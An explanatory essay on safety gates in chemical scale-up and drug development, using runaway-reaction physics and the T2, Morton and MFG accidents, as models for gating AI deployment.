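# Scale-up and phase-gate review in the chemical and drug industries as models for AI deployment

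## What is a safety gate between the laboratory and operations?

Chemical companies and drug developers introduce new products in stages. A chemist makes a few grams of a dye in a flask, a pilot plant makes some kilograms, and then a factory makes tonnes. A drug goes to a small group of volunteers before it goes to thousands of patients. Scale-up is the move from a small quantity or number of users to a larger one. A product that did no harm at one scale may do harm at the next, so both industries place safety gates between stages. A safety gate is a point that a project may not pass until its team has presented the required evidence and someone with the power to refuse has agreed.

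Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also scale up, moving a model from the research team that trained it to other people in the company and later to the public, which may mean millions of people. The gates between these stages are newer than those in the chemical and drug industries, and the developers have set most of them themselves. Before asking whether the older industries' gates would work for AI, it helps to examine the parts of one.

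### The four parts of a gate

A safety gate has four parts: the evidence that the team must show, the person who may refuse, the exposure allowed after passing, and the conditions for going back. The start of a drug trial in the United States has all four. The sponsor, meaning the company or institution that runs the trial and answers for it to the regulator, sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application containing evidence from laboratory and animal tests. The FDA's drug centre has 30 days for its initial review and can block the trial within that time. If the centre does not object, the sponsor may give the drug only to the kind and number of people described in the trial's protocol. According to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, the centre can also order a "clinical hold" on a study already under way if new safety reports or a changed protocol give it cause,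 and the sponsor must deal with that cause before the centre lifts the hold.

Evidence is most useful when the team has written down beforehand what result would be good enough. *Current Practices and a Novel Operational Framework for Planning Research*, a review of studies on digital health programmes, distinguishes several ways researchers moved from one phase to the next. Some went ahead after unfavourable or inconclusive results. Others argued from positive findings but had set no criteria in advance. A third group had set numerical thresholds, often in the form of a traffic light, and only these teams gave outsiders something to check. *Risk in CNS drug discovery*, an article on drugs for the central nervous system, advises companies to settle before the meeting who decides, who is only consulted, and what the choices are.

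Chemists cannot be sure from flask experiments how a large reactor will behave, so a reviewer who waited for certainty would never approve anything. The reviewer can instead limit the next step to a set batch size, number of patients or group of users. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the harm should stay within that limit.

Going back requires somebody to still be checking the plant after start-up. *Controlling Risk during Major Capital Projects* (Bridges and Tew, 2008) describes a risk review for large chemical projects, held three to six months after start-up to catch changes that nobody examined properly while the plant was starting. The British chemical company ICI ended its widely copied six-stage programme of hazard studies (structured reviews of what could go wrong) with a similar check. In *Why we are Wrong to Overlook the Cinderella of Hazard Studies*, Peeling recalls that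 companies often left this check out because the commissioning team had already gone to its next job.

### Three routes from the laboratory into use

A chemical process starts in glassware, where chemists work out the route and make grams of product. Engineers then run the process on a larger scale in a pilot plant and use what they learn to design or adapt the production unit. Most of the risk added by scaling up comes from changes in how heat escapes, as Willmot explains in *Safety by Design*. Automate Yellow 96, a dye for tinting fuel, followed a broadly typical path, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* describes in detail. The American company Morton International began with small reactions at Hounslow in England in 1986 and made larger experimental batches there over the next two years. Its researchers in Paterson, New Jersey, then reworked the process,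 and the company ran six trial batches of 80 to 425 gallons in Ringwood, Illinois. The Paterson plant made the first production batch in a 1,000-gallon kettle in September 1990. When a company has to build a new plant, Bridges and Tew put the time from concept to commissioning at 12 to 36 months, with four to seven risk reviews along the way.

A drug starts as a molecule that looks promising in the laboratory. The FDA divides the rest of its development into preclinical research, clinical research, FDA review and monitoring after sale. Preclinical research has traditionally meant laboratory and animal tests, but the FDA (2026) clarified in a September rule that sponsors may use non-animal methods where appropriate. Clinical research tests the drug in people, in phases of growing size. The sponsor then submits all its data, and the agency decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug. Most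 candidates are not approved. Unwin, Challis and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, cite a 13.8% likelihood of approval for a drug that enters the first phase of trials.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers of an AI model first collect and filter text, images and other data. They then spend weeks or months on pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data and the model picks up general patterns. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. They usually alternate this work with tests until the results meet their specification. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use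 the resulting system before the public does, or instead of the public. Developers can release a model to outsiders by giving them access over the internet or by letting anyone download a copy. After release, they keep updating the model, often by more fine-tuning, without repeating pre-training. Some developers have a frontier safety framework, a set of published rules on which safeguards each ability requires before work continues.

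The stages of AI development overlap and repeat, so it is harder than in a chemical project to tell where one stage ends and where to put a gate. Outsiders also know little about AI systems that companies deploy internally, whereas a plant inspector can at least see that a company has built a bigger reactor.

### The commercial stage-gate process

Many companies already hold meetings called gates for a different purpose, which is to decide whether to keep investing in a new product. Robert Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* describes this process, whose name Cooper first used in print in 1988. It divides the work from idea to launch into stages, with a gate before each. The project team brings documents and results that the company has specified in advance. The gatekeepers, who are senior managers in control of the money and staff for the next stage, judge whether the project is ready and what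 it is worth to the business. They then choose between Go, Kill, Hold and Recycle, which sends the team back to redo work. Cooper likens the process to five-card stud poker, in which the bets rise as the players see more cards. Cooper cites a benchmarking study in which 88% of American firms that develop new products used the process, and a later worldwide survey in which about 54% used it or something similar.

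This gate resembles a safety gate in that it has evidence, a power to refuse and even a way back. But in Cooper's poker analogy the company bets its own money, and it is entitled to make a bad bet. At a safety gate, part of the stake belongs to operators, neighbours, patients or users, who are not there when the decision is made. Cooper names two kinds of criteria for the decision, readiness and business value, so a hazard has to be considered under one of them. A commercial gate will therefore stop a safe product that nobody wants to buy, and it can pass a dangerous one that will sell well, unless the danger appears in the business case.

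Companies nevertheless have good reasons to take both decisions in the same meeting, because much of the evidence is the same. A late drug trial shows both whether the drug works and whether it harms patients. Unwin and colleagues cite analyses in which lack of efficacy accounted for 50–57% of failures in the third phase and safety for 17–35%. In engineering, the safety findings also affect the budget. Independent Project Analysis' *Establishing and Improving the Stage-Gated Process* advises companies to finish a preliminary safety review before they authorise full funding, because most organisations must work every recommendation from it into the project's scope, schedule and cost. *Guidelines for Integrating Process Safety into Engineering Projects* likewise puts hazard identification and a "Stage Gate Review" in the same chapter.

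Safety gates run into trouble when the schedule or budget comes under pressure. Independent Project Analysis examined ten projects at an infrastructure company that spent about $300 million a year on construction and took pride in its speed. Many of the company's project managers had put off the preliminary safety review until the middle of detailed engineering. By then the project had passed its funding gate, and acting on the review meant changing a design that engineers were already drawing up. The managers generally said they had no choice. The case shows how a company can keep its funding gate but delay the safety review until after it. This is a consultancy's account of one unnamed client, so we can't tell from it how common the practice is.

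A governance board also easily becomes a rubber stamp if one member has the authority to dismiss the others' concerns and push the project forward, according to Independent Project Analysis' *Defending the Front-End Loading (FEL) 1 Gate*. Using a dollar limit to decide which projects need review can mislead too. The National Academies' *Proceedings of Government/Industry Forum* (2002) reports that the executive committee of the oil company ChevronTexaco had to review projects above $25 million. That rule is sensible for controlling capital but a poor guide to hazard, since a cheaper project may well be more dangerous.

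After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 with a crew of seven aboard, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board addressed this conflict by recommending a technical authority within NASA that would verify readiness for launch, oversee requests for waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly. The board's condition, quoted by Spaceflight Now, was that the authority "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule and program cost." In a transcript published by SpaceRef, a speaker for the board explained that the shuttle programme would still fly the shuttle but would have to go to somebody else for its technical requirements, and so would not be "deciding its own margins to operate". The board was not asking for more paperwork. It described managers and engineers as overconfident, and criticised them for deferring to layers of regulation instead of the fundamentals of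 safety.

Safety and business questions can still be reviewed in a single meeting, but a refusal on safety grounds has to stand however good the business case is. The person who can refuse should not also be responsible for meeting the launch date.

### Research, operations and the handover

Gates matter partly because the people who develop a product seldom run it for the rest of its life. A research group earns credit for finding something new and getting it to work quickly, and then it moves on. The people who run a plant or a service want the same result every day, and they mostly find novelty a nuisance. When the first group hands the product over to the second, it may be that neither side feels responsible for what the other does not know.

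The incentives on the development side are fairly well documented in the drug industry. *(In)Consistent Performance Feedback and the Locus of Search*, a study of how firms respond to performance targets, reports that companies set yearly goals for the number of drug candidates that pass the early and late stages of testing. Unwin and colleagues add that companies reward project leaders for how fast a compound advances. They also report that early and late development teams often work apart, sometimes on different continents, so what the early team learned about a drug's mechanism does not reach the people who design the large trials. One of their examples, the chronic kidney disease drug bardoxolone methyl, produced impressive gains in a measure of kidney function in mid-sized trials. It advanced rapidly to a trial with more than 2,000 patients, which ended early because of excess cardiovascular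 events. Unwin and colleagues, who are arguing for more detailed studies of blood flow and have the benefit of hindsight, think such studies might have predicted the problem.

In chemical engineering, research staff tend to discuss the technical problems of scale-up and miss the safety problems, according to *Safety During Scale-Up from Lab to Pilot Plant* (2019), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The construction project that follows lasts perhaps three years, but the plant must operate with the design for 20 to 50, as Bridges and Tew point out. They warn that changes of scope are difficult under a fixed-price contract, "even for safety". They recommend involving operations early, with a senior operator on the review team at every phase and a process safety expert, preferably from the plant that will run the unit, who can approve changes or has ready access to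 someone who can. Cooper, writing about commercial projects, also complains that companies often involve operations too late. *Safe Scale up of Chemical Processes* goes further and recommends a single multidisciplinary team for the whole path from laboratory to full scale.

Operators can lack what researchers know about a hazard even when both work for the same company, as they often do at AI developers. This happened with Morton's dye. In April 1989 the researchers at Hounslow faxed the Paterson plant a review of the process. They recommended further tests of how fast the mixture would react under the worst conditions and how fast the finished dye would decompose, and they proposed an emergency method of cooling. Morton did neither. Paterson had a checklist for bringing the dye to full production, but the accompanying memos described a reaction that operators could control by following the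 steps correctly. The plant designed its process from a package of safety information that mentioned the heat of the intended reaction but left out the dye's decomposition and Hounslow's recommendations, although Morton's own rules required both.

The plant had a form to fill in where it should have had a gate, and nobody held up production until the tests were complete. The warning was in the plant's files, but operators and supervisors did not know about it. Over the following years, operators noted on their batch sheets several occasions when the temperature rose faster than expected and went above the limit. Management did not investigate, so nobody connected those notes with what the researchers had written. On 8 April 1998, the 32nd batch became a runaway reaction, which produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it, and the explosion injured nine workers.

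## Why can a reaction that is safe in the laboratory explode in a plant?

A gram of reacting chemicals gives off the same heat in a flask as in a large kettle like Morton's, but in the kettle most of the material is far from a cool wall, so the heat escapes more slowly. Engineers can estimate this effect before they build anything, so a reviewer at a safety gate has something definite to judge.

### The heat balance

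Most of the reactions that chemical companies run are exothermic, meaning that they give off heat. The temperature of a reactor stays steady only while the cooling removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it. Usually a coolant flows through a jacket around the vessel, and the rate of removal is

heat removal = U × A × (T − Tc)

Here A is the area of the wall between the mixture and the coolant, T is the temperature of the mixture, and Tc is the temperature of the coolant. U is a coefficient for how easily heat crosses the wall and the films of liquid on either side. Heat removal is linear in temperature, so if the difference between T and Tc doubles, the mixture loses heat twice as fast.

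Heat production grows with the volume of the mixture, because every litre reacts, and it grows exponentially with temperature. The rate of heat production roughly doubles with every 10 °C rise, according to *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet by ESCIS, an expert commission of the Swiss chemical industry, gives a two- to threefold increase.

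Suppose a coolant at 60 °C removes heat from a mixture at 80 °C as fast as the reaction produces it. If something heats the mixture to 100 °C, the temperature difference doubles, and so does the heat removal. But the reaction rate roughly doubles with each 10 °C rise, so the reaction now produces about four times as much heat. The surplus warms the mixture further, which speeds up the reaction again, and this continues until the ingredients run out or the vessel fails.

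A cooled reactor often has two temperatures at which heat production and heat removal are equal. The lower one is stable because a small rise in temperature increases cooling more than it increases heat production. Near the upper one, heat production increases more, so the temperature keeps rising. ESCIS explains that companies usually want to work at the upper temperature because the reaction is often too slow to be worth running at the lower one. They hold the temperature there by constantly adjusting the jacket or the feed. The temperature may therefore stay steady during normal operation, yet the reaction can run away if the cooling stops.

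### The scale factor

A vessel's volume grows with the cube of its width, but its surface grows only with the square. Willmot compares cubes of one cubic centimetre and one cubic metre; the larger has a hundredth as much surface per unit of volume.

The same arithmetic applies to T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) examines the 2007 explosion there. T2 developed its process in a one-litre reactor and produced in one of 2,450 gallons, about 9,270 litres. An exact enlargement of the first reactor to that volume would be 21 times as wide and as tall, because 21 is the cube root of 9,270. It would have about 440 times the wall surface, so each litre would have only one twenty-first as much wall through which to lose heat. With the same heat-transfer coefficient, U, the temperature difference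 between mixture and coolant would have to be 21 times as large to remove the same heat per litre. If a flask stays in balance 3 °C above its water bath, the plant reactor would have to be 63 °C above its coolant.

Real reactors are not exact enlargements of laboratory vessels. Engineers can add cooling coils, pump the mixture through an external cooler, or choose a boiling solvent that carries heat away as vapour. U also changes with the vessel and the stirring. In one of ESCIS's examples, a 2.5-cubic-metre steel reactor holds sulphuric acid 10 °C warmer than its coolant and loses 9.8 watts per kilogram (W/kg). At half the stirring speed it loses 6.9 W/kg, and a 6.5-cubic-metre enamelled reactor loses at most 4.2 W/kg. The factor of 21 is therefore only a first estimate, but an engineer who ignores it will greatly underestimate the difficulty of cooling.

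### How hot, and how soon?

For the worst case, safety engineers assume adiabatic conditions, in which cooling stops completely and all the heat stays in the mixture. In a large vessel this is fairly realistic, at least for a while. The adiabatic temperature rise is the energy a reaction can release per gram, divided by the heat capacity, which is the energy needed to warm one gram by one degree. ESCIS gives 100 joules per gram (J/g) as typical for an intended reaction, enough to warm the mixture by about 50 °C. A strongly exothermic decomposition may release 2,000 J/g and warm the mixture by 1,000 °C.

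A runaway often has two stages for this reason. First the intended reaction finishes without cooling and brings the mixture to the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR). At that temperature the product, the solvent or the remaining ingredients may begin to decompose, usually with more energy. The first stage depends on how much unreacted material is in the vessel when cooling fails:

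MTSR = process temperature + X × adiabatic temperature rise of the intended reaction

X is the accumulated share, the fraction of the reaction that has yet to happen. It starts at 1 in a batch process, where operators load everything at the beginning. In a semi-batch process, they add one ingredient gradually and can stop the feed, so X may stay low.

The speed of the second stage also matters, because operators need time to act. The time to maximum rate is the interval between the loss of cooling at a given temperature and the moment when the decomposition is fastest. A common estimate is

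time to maximum rate = c × R × T² / (q × E)

where c is the heat capacity, R the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T the starting temperature in kelvin, q the heat output at that temperature and E the activation energy, which measures how strongly the rate depends on temperature. The formula leaves out the slowing of the reaction as material is used up. ESCIS considers this acceptable when the adiabatic rise is large.

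In the lecture *Thermal Process Safety*, Stoessel (2020), a specialist at the testing company TÜV SÜD, quotes a sentence typical of safety reports before 1992: a decomposition reaction with an energy of 500 J/g releases 10 W/kg at 150 °C. Stoessel then asks whether a process at 150 °C is critical, a question few plant managers could have answered from that sentence.

The answer takes two short calculations. With an assumed heat capacity of 1.8 J per gram and kelvin, the adiabatic rise is 500 / 1.8, or about 278 °C, which would bring the mixture to 428 °C. With an assumed activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole, the time to maximum rate is

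1,800 × 8.314 × 423² / (10 × 100,000) ≈ 2,680 seconds

or about 45 minutes. (The heat capacity is per kilogram here, and 150 °C is 423 kelvin.) Stoessel, who rounds the rise to 250 °C, restates the old sentence as a severe thermal explosion within less than an hour.

The mixture would warm slowly at first. An output of 10 W/kg raises its temperature by only a third of a degree a minute, and at that constant rate the decomposition would need almost 14 hours to release all its energy. But the decomposition speeds up as the mixture warms, so the release would take less than an hour. On the same assumptions, for the release to take a full day, the company would have to keep the mixture at about 101 °C, where the decomposition produces only about a quarter of a watt per kilogram.

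### Stoessel's five classes

Stoessel grades the severity of a runaway by the adiabatic temperature rise. Severity is high if the rise is above 200 °C, and low if it is below 50 °C and no pressure builds up. The likelihood of a runaway is high if the time to maximum rate is eight hours or less, and low if it is at least 24 hours, because people who have a day can usually restore cooling or fix the problem another way. The example above is in the worst category on both scales.

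To choose protective measures, Stoessel compares the process temperature with three others: the MTSR, the temperature at which the time to maximum rate is 24 hours (here called the 24-hour temperature), and the technical limit. The technical limit is the boiling point in an open vessel, or the temperature at which the pressure reaches its permitted maximum in a closed one. The order of the four temperatures determines which of five criticality classes the process belongs to.

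| Class | Order, lowest first | What happens if cooling fails | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MTSR, technical limit, 24-hour temperature | The mixture reaches neither limit | No special measure |
| 2 | MTSR, 24-hour temperature, technical limit | The mixture reaches neither limit, but boiling or pressure relief would come too late if it heated further | No special measure, but no long storage while hot |
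| 3 | Technical limit, MTSR, 24-hour temperature | The mixture boils or reaches its pressure limit, without triggering decomposition | Technical measures, such as a condenser or relief valve of the right size |
| 4 | Technical limit, 24-hour temperature, MTSR | Boiling or pressure relief may hold the temperature; if not, decomposition may follow | Technical measures that the company can rely on |
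| 5 | 24-hour temperature below both others | Decomposition starts, and boiling or relief may come too late to stop it | New process design or emergency measures |

One of Stoessel's examples is a reaction in acetone at 40 °C with an adiabatic temperature rise of 135 °C. Operators feed in an ingredient over two hours, and at most 30% of it accumulates. The MTSR is therefore about 81 °C, which is above acetone's boiling point of 56 °C but below the 24-hour temperature of 130 °C, so the process is in class 3. Loading everything at once would raise the MTSR to 175 °C and move the process to class 4.

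The scheme also works for equipment in which no reaction should take place. *Criticality Classes for Physical Unit Operations* (Stoessel, Nanchen and Tran-Van, 2025) replaces the MTSR with the highest temperature that the heating system can reach. In the paper's example, a dryer heated by steam at 160 °C holds a product at 50 °C, and the product is stable only up to 110 °C. The dryer is in class 5, but using hot water instead of steam would move it to class 2.

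Because the scheme uses only temperatures, it can fail when a reaction produces gas. *Review on hazard classification methodology*, a student project by Prach and Zhao, points out that gas may bring a vessel to its pressure limit before the liquid boils. For such reactions, a reviewer also needs pressure measurements.

### How calorimetry supplies the numbers

Laboratories have to measure all these quantities on small samples because, as HSE's *Chemical reactor safety* warns, heating an unknown mixture in a full-size reactor may overwhelm the vessel's protection. No single small test gives all the data, so laboratories work through several.

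HSE recommends starting with the literature and with calculations from molecular structure. Peroxides and nitro compounds, for example, are known to be reactive. These checks do not replace testing. The next step is screening tests, in which an instrument heats a few milligrams of material and records the temperature at which it begins to give off heat. ESCIS cautions that this "onset" temperature depends on the instrument's sensitivity and heating rate, so it is not a fixed property of the material.

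A reaction calorimeter measures the intended reaction under conditions close to those in the plant, usually in one or two litres. In one common design, a thermostat holds the mixture at the chosen temperature by adjusting the temperature of the liquid in the jacket. The difference between the two temperatures, multiplied by a calibrated factor for the wall, gives the heat output at each moment. Adding up this output gives the total heat of reaction, and a controlled change of temperature gives the heat capacity. In a semi-batch process, chemists can also compare the amount of ingredient fed in with the heat released so far to calculate the accumulated share X and identify when a cooling failure would do most harm.

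To study a runaway reaction, laboratories use an adiabatic calorimeter, which lets very little heat escape. Wright and Rogers, in *Adiabatic Dewar Calorimeter*, describe a simple version that reproduces the low heat losses of a full-scale plant. The instrument records the sample's temperature over time as it reacts, and engineers can use this record to calculate the heat output, the time to maximum rate and the size of emergency vent needed.

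A case in ESCIS's booklet shows why heat loss matters. On a Friday evening, a plant could not finish emptying a reactor that held up to 2,600 kilograms of a molten intermediate product. Laboratory tests had shown that the material lost 1% of its content a day at 90 °C, and the staff accepted that loss for the weekend. But the laboratory had measured the figure at constant temperature, with the heat escaping. In the unstirred reactor, the heat stayed in the melt, and on Sunday evening the vessel burst and its cover went through the roof.

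### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

A chemical engineer and a chemist founded T2 in 1996 as a solvent-blending business. In 1998 the president of a fuel-additive distributor asked them to make methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl (MCMT), which raises the octane rating of petrol. Neither owner had worked with reactive processes, and they waited two years before agreeing. The chemist worked mainly from patents of the late 1950s and early 1960s. Patents describe how to make a substance but generally not what can go wrong, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no published information on the reactivity hazards of making MCMT. One 1960 patent, though, suggested that two of the ingredients, sodium and the solvent diglyme, react with each other slightly above the temperature T2 later used.

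In 2000 and 2001 the chemist ran about 110 test batches in the one-litre glass reactor to establish the chemistry and find the best yield. By the chemist's account, the temperature never passed 380 °F (193 °C) and the mixture never heated up violently. The reactor needed occasional heating but no cooling, as one would expect of a small vessel, which loses heat quickly.

T2 then built a full-scale plant, and the Board's account doesn't mention a pilot plant before it. Because money was short, the company bought a used reactor from 1962 and had it refurbished. One of its design consultants saw the need for a HAZOP, a structured review of what happens if conditions deviate from the design, but the Board found no evidence that T2 carried one out.

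The first full-scale batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly, and T2 added cooling to the first step of the procedure. Batch 5 had a runaway reaction. Batch 10 also got hotter than expected, but the problem was less severe. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches and never repeated a recipe to isolate the cause. After batch 11, in May 2004, the owner who was a chemical engineer wrote to investors that the plant had started up successfully.

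In July 2005, T2 increased its batch size by one-third, starting with batch 42. The Board found no record of any new chemical or process analysis. The larger batches could release a third more energy, and they probably changed the cooling and pressure relief requirements. Even a small increase can matter. In 2006, managers at Synthron, in North Carolina, enlarged a recipe because an order was slightly above the normal batch size, and the runaway reaction killed one worker and injured 14. By December 2007, T2 was making three batches of MCMT a week.

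In the first step, which was the dangerous one, operators loaded sodium, diglyme and methylcyclopentadiene dimer, sealed the reactor and heated it. All the ingredients were in the vessel before the reaction began, so operators could not slow it in an emergency by stopping a feed. At about 300 °F (149 °C) the operator turned off the heating and let the reaction's own heat warm the mixture, and at about 360 °F (182 °C) started the cooling. The sodium and diglyme began to react violently with each other above 390 °F (199 °C).

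The cooling system had to keep the mixture below this point, but a blocked pipe, a stuck valve or a wrong temperature reading could each disable it. City water entered the jacket through one control valve and boiled away as steam. Employees told investigators that T2 ran the cooling components until they broke. The plant had a second source of water, but the operator could not use it immediately. Earlier procedures had included instructions for a loss of cooling, but these were missing from the version in use in 2007.

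The last safeguard was a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to release pressure. T2 had sized it for the hydrogen the reaction gave off in normal operation, and employees said it would burst at 400 pounds per square inch (psi). The Board calculated that once the second reaction had started, a relief device with that setting would probably not have saved the reactor, whatever its size. A disk set at 75 psi would probably have opened during the first reaction, letting liquid boil off and carry away heat and ingredients. In one of Stoessel's calculations, for a different reaction, a relief valve that opens at 0.5 bar also has less heat to handle (240 W/kg) than one that opens at 4 bar (450 W/kg).

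At 1:23 p.m. on 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the process operator had a colleague telephone the owners, who were off site, to report a cooling problem. Both came back. The chemical engineer went to the control room and the reactor, told an employee to expect a fire, motioned people away and returned to the control room. At 1:33 p.m. the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed the engineer, the process operator and two other operators. It injured 32 people, including 28 members of the public at neighbouring businesses, and threw debris up to a mile away.

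The Board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, but it could not say which part had failed. It then ran 12 laboratory tests on T2's recipe. In open test cells, evaporation cooled the mixture, so the tests did not show the full force of the runaway. In sealed cells, the second reaction raised the temperature at up to 1,300 °C a minute and the pressure at 32,000 psi a minute, and the cells burst. One of these samples weighed 49 grams, so the hazard could be detected on an even smaller scale than T2 had used, if the test kept the heat in and let the temperature pass 390 °F.

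Prach and Zhao put T2's process in class 5. This fits the Board's findings, because a cooling failure could start the second reaction before the rupture disk opened, although the Board did not measure their 24-hour temperature of 380 °F. Under Stoessel's scheme, a reviewer would have sent the process back for redesign or required emergency measures.

Nobody outside the company had to make that judgment. T2's chemicals were not on the lists that trigger the main federal rules for preventing chemical accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had already found that more than half of 167 serious reactive accidents in the United States between 1980 and 2001 involved chemicals outside those rules.

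### Tests, anomalies and a run of successes

Like T2, MFG Chemical tested for yield and found out little about hazards before its accident in Dalton, Georgia, in April 2004. Its laboratory tests aimed at high yield and low cost, and they gave no sign of a further reaction that would need more cooling. MFG then made three test batches in a 30-gallon reactor before moving to a 4,000-gallon one. If the two reactors had the same shape, the larger one had about a fifth as much surface per unit of volume. According to the European Commission's (2016) review of 90 runaway accidents, the operators also added all the ingredients and the catalyst at once, although they had added material in steps in the first two test batches. The first production batch ran away and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital.

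A small test can miss a dangerous reaction because it never reaches the temperature at which the reaction starts, or because it loses so much heat that the reaction never gets going. Running more similar tests solves neither problem. T2's 110 batches were good evidence about yield, but the chemist had kept them all below the temperature at which the dangerous reaction starts.

The unexpected heating in T2's early batches was the best warning the company received, because it came from the real reactor. T2 treated it as an operating problem and tried to solve it by adding cooling and changing the recipe. These changes made the process run, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that employees came to expect the chemical engineer to be able to control any future incident. When an adjustment returns the temperature to normal, people can easily think they have explained why it rose. Morton's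 managers made a similar mistake with their dye, which had temperature problems in eight earlier batches, according to the European Commission.

The long run of batches after number 11 was statistically weak evidence that the adjustments had worked, though it must have looked like proof. From batch 42 to batch 174, T2 made 133 batches of the larger size without an explosion. If every batch had the same independent chance of exploding, this record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 2.2%, which at three batches a week means an explosion about every 15 weeks. The batches were not really alike, because valves wear and mineral scale can build up in a cooling jacket, so the risk may have been rising. Batches with working cooling also gave almost no information about what the mixture does without it.

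Some accidents are too rare to show up in a few years of production, so safety engineers estimate their frequency by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to them. In an example of Stoessel's, the cold water supply fails once a year. One failure in five comes in the last two hours of the feed, when enough material has accumulated to be dangerous, and the escaping vapour ignites in one in a hundred of those cases. Multiplying these figures gives one explosion in 500 years before any safeguard is counted. An automatic device that stops the feed reduces the estimate tenfold, but engineers do not lower it for emergency cooling that an operator has to start by hand.

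The figures in such a calculation are partly judgment, and it covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. T2's owners were probably unaware of the second reaction, so they would not have included it. The Board thinks a thorough HAZOP would probably have shown that T2 needed to test how the mixture behaved at higher temperatures and how much the plant's cooling and pressure relief could handle.

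## What must a chemical project show before it moves to the next stage?

T2's owners never held a HAZOP, but a HAZOP held at the wrong time may also achieve little. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), who developed the method in the 1960s, learned this by using it. If they held the study too early, the meeting turned into a discussion of how to design the plant, and they might have to repeat it. Once the design was frozen, they had little chance of removing a hazard. Pilkington's *How to Assess Hazards* gives this as the reason ICI spread its reviews over six hazard studies, from the first concept to the running plant.

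Parts of the idea are older than ICI's programme. In 1960 Thackara, Robb and Hall-Craggs, in *An Approach to the Problems of Process Hazards in Plant Design*, described how Thomas Hedley, a British subsidiary of Procter & Gamble, checked new plants. Its process safety department held a general study early in the design and a detailed one when the flow charts were complete, then inspected the plant before start-up. It rated each hazard from A to C for seriousness and from 1 to 3 for likelihood. Where practicable, the company built in protection against all A hazards and those rated B1, B2 or C1, and it relied on good operation for the rest.

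### The hazard studies from 0 to 7

ICI's programme dates from about 1970. Engineers have since added Study 0, to look for ways to avoid hazards altogether, and Study 7, to prepare for demolition. The table follows Crawley's *Identification of Hazards* and, for some of the questions, Crawley's *Hazards Studies on a New Project*. "Sanction" is the company's approval of the project's main budget.

| Study | When | Question | Evidence | Before the project goes on |
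|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Inherent safety | During research | Can the process do without the hazard? | Other chemical routes, smaller quantities, milder conditions | The team knows which routes are viable |
| 1. Concept | Well before sanction | Is any problem so serious that the project should stop? | Toxicity, heat of reaction, effluent, transport of materials | No such problem remains |
| 2. Front-end engineering | Before sanction | What are the major hazards, and which safety features do they need? | Risk assessments, layout, behaviour during start-up and shutdown | The team has dealt with the problems from Study 1 and made the risks as low as reasonably practicable |
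| 3. Detailed design | Before the design is frozen | Will this design start, run and stop safely? | HAZOP, pressure-relief studies, shutdown systems | The team has dealt with the problems from Study 2 |
| 4. Construction | After the design is frozen | Did the builders follow the design? | Comparison of the plant with the drawings, section by section | Nobody has missed a modification |
| 5. Commissioning | Before start-up | Is everything ready? | Operating instructions, training, tests of automatic shutdowns | All of these are in place |
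| 6. After start-up | After about a year | What went well, and what went wrong? | Operating experience | The company has updated its design guides |
| 7. Demolition | Before demolition | How can workers take the plant down safely? | Strength of the structure, proof that equipment is clean, disposal routes | The order of removal is settled |

The early studies are cheap because few people are working on the project. Crawley estimates that the design team on a large project may grow from ten people at the concept stage to 1,000 during detailed design. Peeling describes a project that benefited from an early study. Chemists were scaling up a reaction whose product ended up in the heavier of two liquid layers, and they knew that the reaction worked just as well in a solvent lighter than water. Because the choice of solvent came up early, they could change it, which made the process safer and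 the product easier to separate.

Repeating the review also helps catch what the team missed the first time. Pilkington supposes, for the sake of argument, that each review finds 95% of the hazardous events. If two reviews were independent, they would both miss only one event in 400. But the events the first review misses are the hard ones to find, so a second review of the same kind will find fewer than 95% of them. ICI therefore used more rigorous methods as the project advanced.

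Pilkington considers Study 2 the most critical, because it is the last good opportunity to change the process itself. The usual method at that point is hazard identification (HAZID). The team starts with a serious accident, such as the collapse of a structure, and works out what would have to fail for it to happen. A HAZOP works in the opposite direction, from a small departure to its consequences. According to Crawley, HAZOPs tend to find problems expected every 10 to 100 years and to miss major accidents expected less than once in 1,000 years.

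Smaller companies can manage with fewer reviews. Lihou, in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time* (1990), recommends three for small projects: one of the concept, one of the detailed drawings and one of the tasks operators will carry out. Lihou also warns that a team that skimps on the concept when scaling up leaves questions "to be decided during commissioning", because the designers have tried to reproduce "what was achieved, not what was done, in the laboratory or pilot plant."

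### How a HAZOP works

According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a page of British defence safety guidance, ICI had tried various ways of reviewing its plants and concluded that the quality of a review depended too much on who took part. ICI's engineers adapted a technique called critical examination, in which a team asks a fixed set of questions about every part of a job, and applied it to the design of a phenol plant in 1963. Several ICI divisions were developing the idea at about the same time, and it became the HAZOP through trial and error.

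The team usually includes a designer and somebody who will operate the plant. A facilitator leads it and a scribe keeps the record. They work from the piping and instrument diagram, which shows every pipe, valve and sensor, and proceed as follows:

1. They choose a part of the design, such as one pipe, in which conditions stay the same throughout.
2. The designer states its intention, with figures for flow, temperature, pressure and composition.
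3. They take one of these quantities and combine it with a guide word: no, more, less, reverse or other than. "No" and "flow", for example, give "no flow".
4. They look for causes of this deviation and work out the consequences.
5. They note which safeguards the design already has.
6. If these may not be enough, they record an action and the person responsible for it.
7. When they have tried every useful combination, they mark the pipe on the drawing with a highlighter and go on to the next.

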